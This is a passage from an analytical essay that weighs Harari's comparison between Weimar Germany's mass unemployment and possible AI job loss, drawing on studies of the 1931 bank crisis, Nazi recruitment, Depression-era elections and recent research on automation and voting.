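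Some historians think Brüning wanted the hardship. The introduction to Brecht's *Arnold Brecht on Heinrich Brüning’s Policy of Deflation* (1967), a memoir by a former senior civil servant, states that Brüning deliberately exploited the crisis to get rid of reparations. This is compatible with Borchardt's argument, since Brüning could have had few options and still tried to use the crisis to his advantage. He probably had to cut a good deal, though perhaps not as much or for as long as he did.

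### The bank failure of July 1931

In July 1931 Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, collapsed after a big textile firm defaulted on its loans. Savers rushed to withdraw their money, the banks closed, and a second large bank, Dresdner, failed. Using data on 209 cities and towns, Doerr and colleagues compared those that had a Danatbank branch, or firms that relied heavily on the bank, with those that had neither. Between September 1930 and July 1932 the Nazi vote rose by about 17 percentage points on average, and by 2.9 points more in the Danatbank cities. There had been no such gap in earlier elections, which makes it more likely that Danatbank's failure caused it.

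Danatbank's failure also hurt local economies. Between 1928 and 1934, incomes fell by almost 8 percentage points more in cities linked to the bank than elsewhere, and unemployment rose faster there from 1931 to 1932, though not before. But economic distress alone does not seem to explain the Nazis' extra gains in these cities, because cities linked to Dresdner lost about as much income and the Nazis made no extra gains there.

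Doerr and colleagues attribute the contrast to anti-Semitism. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi papers blamed him personally for the crisis. Dresdner also had Jewish managers, but the press paid them far less attention. Where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before the First World War, Danatbank's failure added 6 points to the Nazi gain, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere. The 6-point figure is less certain because it comes from only 44 cities, but a separate comparison based on the history of pogroms gives a similar result.

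The Dresdner result suggests that lost income alone was not enough to turn people into Nazi voters. At least in the cities, it also seems to have mattered who people could be persuaded to blame. The bank failure was therefore a cause of Nazi support in addition to unemployment, though to some extent it also contributed by raising unemployment.

The panic's local effects added little to the national Nazi vote. The cities in the study had nearly 20 million inhabitants, less than a third of the German population. Even if all of them had been Danatbank cities, an extra 2.9 percentage points there would have added less than one point nationally. The panic may also have radicalised people all over Germany, as the Nazi press believed, but a comparison between cities can't measure that.

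### Clubs and party members

Discontented voters also needed someone to recruit them. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted the clubs and associations, such as choirs and bowling clubs, in 229 German towns and cities. People joined the Nazi Party faster in places with more clubs per resident, although such groups are often thought to be good for democracy. An increase of one standard deviation in club density went with at least 15% faster entry, and towns with more party members later gave the party more votes. The likely reason is that party members could recruit fellow club members, who already knew and trusted them.

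Satyanath and colleagues found no such link in states with more stable governments. In Prussia, by far the largest state, the link was "small and insignificant", according to UCLA Anderson Review, whereas in unstable states elsewhere it was highly significant. This is a correlation, and stable states may have differed in other ways, but it is some evidence that the clubs were less useful to the Nazis where government was more stable.

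The clubs supplement unemployment as an explanation. They already existed in 1928, when the Nazis were still a fringe party, so they can't explain when the party began to grow, though they help explain how it could grow so quickly once people were ready to listen.

### How Hitler became chancellor

Brüning fell at the end of May 1932 because he lost Hindenburg's confidence, not because of a vote. Schleicher had been working against him, and landowners close to the president objected to a plan to settle unemployed people on bankrupt estates in the east. In July his successor, Papen, used an emergency decree to remove Prussia's Social Democrat-led government. The republicans lost their last important stronghold and control of the largest police force in Germany.

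After the Nazis became the largest party that month, Hitler demanded the chancellorship, and Hindenburg turned him down. In September the Reichstag voted against Papen by 512 to 42, and he called another election. The Nazis lost ground in November. Papen had begun to ease austerity with tax credits and public works, and the economy showed some signs of recovery. Schleicher replaced him in December and tried but failed to win over part of the Nazi Party.

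Papen wanted to get back into power. On 4 January 1933 he met Hitler at the house of a banker in Cologne, and over the following weeks they worked out a joint government. Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone new elections, but Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January. Papen and others around Hindenburg assured him that conservative ministers could control Hitler, who would have only two other Nazis in the cabinet. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January.

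Henry Ashby Turner argued in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that a handful of men brought about Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933, and that a military government under Schleicher had been a real alternative. It is hard to see the appointment as inevitable. At this point, as Harari suggests, conservatives mattered more than voters. They were not responding to a rise in unemployment or in the Nazi vote. The party's losses may even have helped Hitler by making him look easier to manage.

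But Papen and Schleicher dealt with Hitler because he had the millions of supporters they lacked, most of whom he had won during the depression. Their intrigues were a separate cause of Weimar's collapse, but they could only work because of those votes.

### From chancellor to dictator

When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his coalition had no majority and Hindenburg could still dismiss him. He insisted on a new election and used the weeks before it to change the balance of power. Hermann Göring, who now controlled the Prussian police, enrolled about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly Nazi stormtroopers. After the Reichstag fire, a decree suspended civil liberties under Article 48, which had been the normal way to govern for years. The decree also let the national government take over the states, which it did within days of the March election.

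The Nazis and their nationalist partners together won 52%, enough to pass ordinary laws. Hitler wanted an Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that broke the constitution. Passing it required two-thirds of the votes. The government arrested the Communist deputies or drove them into hiding, so none of the 81 could take part, but it still needed votes from other parties. The Centre agreed to support the act after Hitler promised to respect the rights of the Church. Stormtroopers filled the building during the vote on 23 March, and the act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

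The events of these eight weeks depended mainly on control of the police, the emergency powers and the decision of the Centre and smaller parties to give in. Unemployment explains little about them.

### Was mass unemployment necessary, and was it enough?

The best argument that mass unemployment was necessary for Weimar's collapse is that the Nazis won under 3% of the vote in 1928. By then Germany had already been through defeat, Versailles and hyperinflation, the republic had Article 48 and a monarchist president, and local clubs were already established. Nearly every later step depended on the slump in some way. Without a surge in unemployment, the insurance scheme would not have run out of money, and the Grand Coalition would have had one less reason to break up. Brüning would have had a much smaller deficit to close, and Papen would have had little use for Hitler as the leader of a fringe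 party.

That argument is stronger for the depression as a whole than for unemployment alone. Falling prices hurt farmers and bank failures hurt savers, and both groups could have turned against the republic even if fewer people had been out of work. The Nazis had already won 11% of the vote in Thuringia's state election in December 1929, before the worst of the job losses. Still, a depression of that size in an industrial country is hard to imagine without mass unemployment, so the distinction may not matter much in practice.

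Unemployment was not sufficient to bring Hitler to power, though. It was extremely high throughout the second half of 1932, so it can't explain why Hindenburg turned Hitler down in August, with the Nazis at their peak, and appointed him in January, after they had lost votes. By then, Papen had sided with Hitler and Hindenburg had stopped trusting Schleicher.

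## Whether the German case applies to AI job loss

Mass unemployment alone does not seem enough to end a democracy, since the Great Depression put people out of work in most of the industrial world and many democracies survived the early 1930s. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines how typical Germany was, using the results of 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. It measures the slump by the change in GDP, the total value of what a country produces, so its results are only indirect evidence about unemployment.

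### Other countries in the Depression

Poor growth over three years or more raised the far-right vote, which fits Harari's "three years" quite well, but a single bad year had no reliable effect. The Communist vote showed no such link, so Germany was unusual in that both extremes grew together.

The effect on the far right was also much smaller than the German results might suggest. De Bromhead and colleagues estimate that a slump as deep as Germany's was associated with a rise of 4.7 percentage points in the far-right vote, or 7.8 points in countries that had not been democracies before 1914. In Germany, the far-right vote rose by 40 points between 1928 and 1932, or by 19 if one counts two older right-wing parties as extreme from the start. Even the larger estimate accounts for only a fifth to two-fifths of the German rise.

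The far right's gains after 1929 depended heavily on a country's history. Its vote rose by less than 1.5 points in countries that had been democracies before the First World War, and the depth of the slump made little difference there. It rose by more than 8 points in countries that had lost the war, even leaving out Germany, and by 2.5 points in the others. Far-right parties also gained 7.5 points where they already had seats in parliament, compared with 1.3 points where they had none.

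These conditions are hard to separate with only 28 countries, because most of the older democracies had also won the war or stayed out of it. The extreme right still made substantial gains in one of these democracies, Belgium, though democracy there lasted until the German invasion of 1940.

The United States had nearly every advantage on this list. It was an old democracy, it had been on the winning side in the First World War, and its electoral system gave small parties almost no chance. American voters punished their government in 1932 much as German voters did, but the main opposition party accepted the constitution. The Socialist and Communist candidates for president together won under 3% of the vote. Roosevelt took the dollar off gold within weeks of his inauguration, which Brüning could not or would not do with the Reichsmark. We can't tell from one country which of these things saved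 American democracy, but it survived high unemployment for the rest of the decade, much longer than three years.

Greece and Spain provide a more recent test, in conditions even more like Weimar's. Unemployment in both countries was around 25% from 2012 to 2014. Neither could devalue, since both used the euro, and both governments were cutting spending under pressure from creditors. Both were also fairly young democracies, dating from the 1970s. In Greece the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn won about 7% of the vote, and in Spain the far right stayed negligible until late in the decade. Pensions, benefits and European loans eased the hardship in a way that nothing did in 1932. Still, both democracies survived almost exactly the unemployment Harari describes, which is probably the best evidence against treating his German example as a general rule.

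### Financial crises and other slumps

The kind of slump seems to matter too. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to extremes*, compared more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. Their summary of the research, *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), reports that the far-right vote rose by about a third in the five years after a banking crisis, for example from 6% to 8%. Most of the political effects had faded after ten years. Ordinary recessions, and even very deep slumps without a financial crash, caused significantly less political instability.

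Germany had a banking crisis in July 1931, whereas AI could cause mass job loss without one. This weakens Harari's warning, but how much depends on why financial crises affect politics differently from other slumps. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock, but that they blame a banking crash on greed and bad policy, and resent the bailouts. Voters might also find AI job loss inexcusable, because particular companies would be choosing to replace their staff and getting rich from it. They could blame the owners of those companies, who are at least as well known as the Jewish banker whom the Nazi press blamed for the 1931 crisis.

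A crash in AI investment could also cause a financial crisis. People would then lose their jobs because AI investments had earned too little, which is nearly the opposite of what Harari has in mind.

### How many jobs AI has taken so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The total is roughly 0.1% of the American labour force. Goldman also estimates that data-centre building has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

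The layoff count is a rough guide at best. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning AI because it sounds bad. The count also misses people who were never hired, such as graduates looking for a first job, and they may be the first to be harmed. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in which some firms had become more reluctant to fill entry-level positions. Even so, Antoniades and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of widespread job loss at the end of 2025.

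Some forecasts are far worse. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Going from 4% to 10% would put about ten million more Americans out of work, around fifty times Goldman's count. The top of Amodei's range is slightly above the 17 or 18% of the whole German workforce who were unemployed in 1932, and unemployment could rise about as fast as it did in Germany. The slow start is some evidence against this forecast, but the five years run until 2030. The figures so far weaken the comparison with Weimar on speed, though it would hold if Amodei's forecast came true.

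### How losing work to AI would differ

Germans in the 1920s also argued about machines. Firms introduced assembly lines, mechanical coal cutters and American methods of timing work, changes known as "rationalisation". Trade unions mostly supported this at first because they hoped for higher wages and cheaper goods, but became more critical as unemployment persisted. In 1931 the Austrian socialist Otto Bauer wrote of *Fehlrationalisierung*, or misguided rationalisation, meaning machinery that saved a firm money but cost society more by leaving people out of work. Americans had similar worries. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes the US labour secretary asking in 1927 whether mechanisation merely "dispenses with" workers.

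Rationalisation may partly explain why unemployment was already above 6% in 1928, but it can't explain much of the later rise. When machines replace workers, a factory makes as much as before or more. German industrial output roughly halved between 1928 and 1932, so the main cause must have been that people and firms were buying far less.

This difference weakens Harari's warning. When demand collapses, everybody gets poorer, including the shopkeepers and farmers who moved furthest to the Nazis. If AI does the work, the goods and services still exist, and a government could in principle tax the gains and pay the people who lost out. The economist Italo Colantone makes this point about industrial robots in comments published by Bocconi University, where he says the firms that adopt them are successful and so create resources for redistribution. The German problem could still occur locally,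 since a café near an office that has laid off half its staff loses customers however well the national economy is doing.

Politicians aren't talking much about compensation, though. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the speakers' proposals for responding to AI's effects on work, 55% were about investment and helping firms adopt AI, and only 2.3% were about compensating workers.

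Money may not make up for losing a job. Jacobs, who works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most of the workers said they would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120% of it. The question was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if given a real offer. But Jacobs also points to earlier research in which welfare payments failed to stop workers hurt by automation from turning to populist parties. So greater output makes a catastrophe less likely, but it does little to reduce the resentment of people who liked their work or were proud of it.

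The two kinds of job loss would also hit different people. The German slump was worst for industrial workers, while AI mostly affects office work. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) estimates automation exposure in American counties from the local mix of occupations and from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude model. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, including Manhattan and San Francisco. But exposure varies only modestly, from about 10% in the least exposed states to 17% in the most exposed. Muro and colleagues also stress that exposure is not the same as job loss.

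Educated city workers have mostly not supported the radical right, which weakens Harari's warning a little, but nobody has seen how they vote after large numbers of them lose their careers. The closest German evidence is the link between white-collar unemployment and the Nazi vote in Catholic regions, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Duration probably strengthens the warning. German unemployment fell again within a few years, whereas a translator or programmer may find that the old job never comes back. Omelchenko (2026), in *Crisis, Disengagement, and Structural Realignment*, offers a simple model of why this could matter. Let S be the share of voters who support radical parties, β the rate at which those parties recruit from the mainstream, and μ the rate at which their supporters return to it. In the simplest version, S changes over time according to

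dS/dt = S[β(1 − S) − μ]

If β is no bigger than μ, radical support dies out. Otherwise, the mainstream share settles at μ/β, provided the radicals had some support at the start. With β at 0.25 and μ at 0.20, for example, the mainstream ends up with 80% and the radicals with 20%, whatever their starting shares. A temporary crisis changes S, but S then drifts back toward the same end point, which only a lasting change in β or μ can move.

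Two years of unemployment followed by a return to the old job is like the temporary crisis. Having to retrain every few years, as Harari's worker does, might raise β permanently. This is only theory, and Omelchenko does not estimate the effect of job loss on either number. The model also assumes that elections continue, but the Nazi surge only had to be big enough in January 1933 and did not have to last.

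Governments today can respond in ways that Brüning, with a small unemployment insurance scheme and a currency tied to gold, could not. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US central bank cut interest rates to nearly zero and Congress voted to send money to most households. Unemployment reached almost 15% in April but fell below 7% by December. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, Reason's review of *Nexus*, criticizes Harari for tending to assume that trends will continue and nobody will counter them. This is a bit unfair to the Weimar passage, since Harari mentions the New Deal there, but the criticism applies to anyone who draws conclusions about AI directly from German unemployment.

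But central banks would be less useful against job losses from AI than against a depression. Cheap borrowing encourages people to spend, which helps if firms have laid off workers for lack of customers. It does not make a person cheaper than a machine, and it may help firms pay for the machine. Benefits would still protect people's incomes, so this difference weakens the warning overall, though less than the experience of 2020 might suggest.

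### Robots and the radical right

Automation has already affected elections without causing mass unemployment. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread, because a person's current job can hide the effects of automation. For example, a welder who lost a factory job to a robot and now delivers parcels would seem to have little to do with robots. They multiplied the chance of each job by how easily machines can do it, then accounted for how fast the country was adopting robots.

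More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, someone three-quarters of the way up the scale of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than someone a quarter of the way up. This is a large effect, since the average radical-right vote in the sample was only about 5%. It remained when Anelli and colleagues accounted for other known reasons for voting this way, such as hostility to immigration. Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

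This evidence helps the part of Harari's argument that the Weimar figures could not support, because here insecure work seems to have affected how people voted even when they were not unemployed. But none of the 13 democracies fell because of robots, and voting for the radical right is not the same as voting for dictatorship. Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of trade unions may partly explain why the reaction went to the right. That would fit Weimar, where unemployed workers, many of them from areas with strong unions, leaned towards the Communists.

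### What AI is doing to politics

Studies of AI and voting contradict one another. In *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, a study of 26 European countries, people in jobs more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right, apparently because they blamed migrants and had lost trust in politics. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that exposed workers in Western Europe were less likely to support the populist right or the left, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Its explanation is that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid.

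The first result comes from surveys between 2016 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Hardly any respondents could have lost a job to a chatbot, so the result may reflect the kind of people who do this work more than any effect of AI on them.

Antoniades and colleagues compared actual votes, county by county, in the 2020 and 2024 American presidential elections. The Democrats did better where job advertisements asking for AI skills had grown more relative to the number of unemployed people. A typical difference between counties (one standard deviation) went with a Democratic gain of 3.4 percentage points. They think voters were rewarding the party in the White House for a good local economy, and that educated newcomers added to its vote. The effect seems very large for a change of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies. Counties that attract AI jobs differ from others in many ways, and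 the statistical controls may not account for all of them. The study is also about places where AI created jobs, so it can't show what would happen where AI destroyed them.

Research on attitudes gives more support to Harari. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs found that, among 37,079 people surveyed in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy. To test whether this belief affects attitudes to democracy, they then gave about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States a description of AI as either replacing jobs or creating them. People who read that AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) points out that this happened although AI had so far had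 only a limited effect on employment. Fear of job loss can therefore do some political damage by itself, as Harari argued in 2018, though answers given just after reading a short text may not last.

The same people also became less willing to get involved in politics over AI, whereas turnout in Weimar Germany rose from about 76% in 1928 to 84% in July 1932. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and nearly as many wanted politicians to step in. Around 43% said they would sign a petition about it, but only about 3% did. Warnings may not change this much. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang gave people dates ranging from 2026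 to 2060 for when AI could transform the economy, and the earlier dates made them only slightly more worried.

There is also no clear link yet between fear of AI and populist voting. In Jacobs's survey, people who thought AI would take their job were no more likely than others to support populist or right-wing parties. One reason may be that these parties haven't offered them anything on the subject. Chueri and Törnberg find that the radical right mostly praises AI as an opportunity, much as the mainstream right does, while the radical left calls most clearly for restricting it. Even in 2026, work and AI together took up less than 1% of speeches.

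That could change quickly. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers and make products worse and more expensive. People in this group were more likely than optimists to want less immigration, and the Americans among them were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020. Those votes came two years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused them, but they suggest which politicians these people might listen to.

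Borwein and colleagues compare AI with the opening of world trade rather than with Weimar, which is the better comparison for the job losses seen so far. Trade made countries richer overall, but some groups lost out, and populist parties gained from the backlash. When earlier waves of automation cost people their jobs, the same parties often blamed trade and migrants instead of automation. A party could do that again with AI while still praising the technology.
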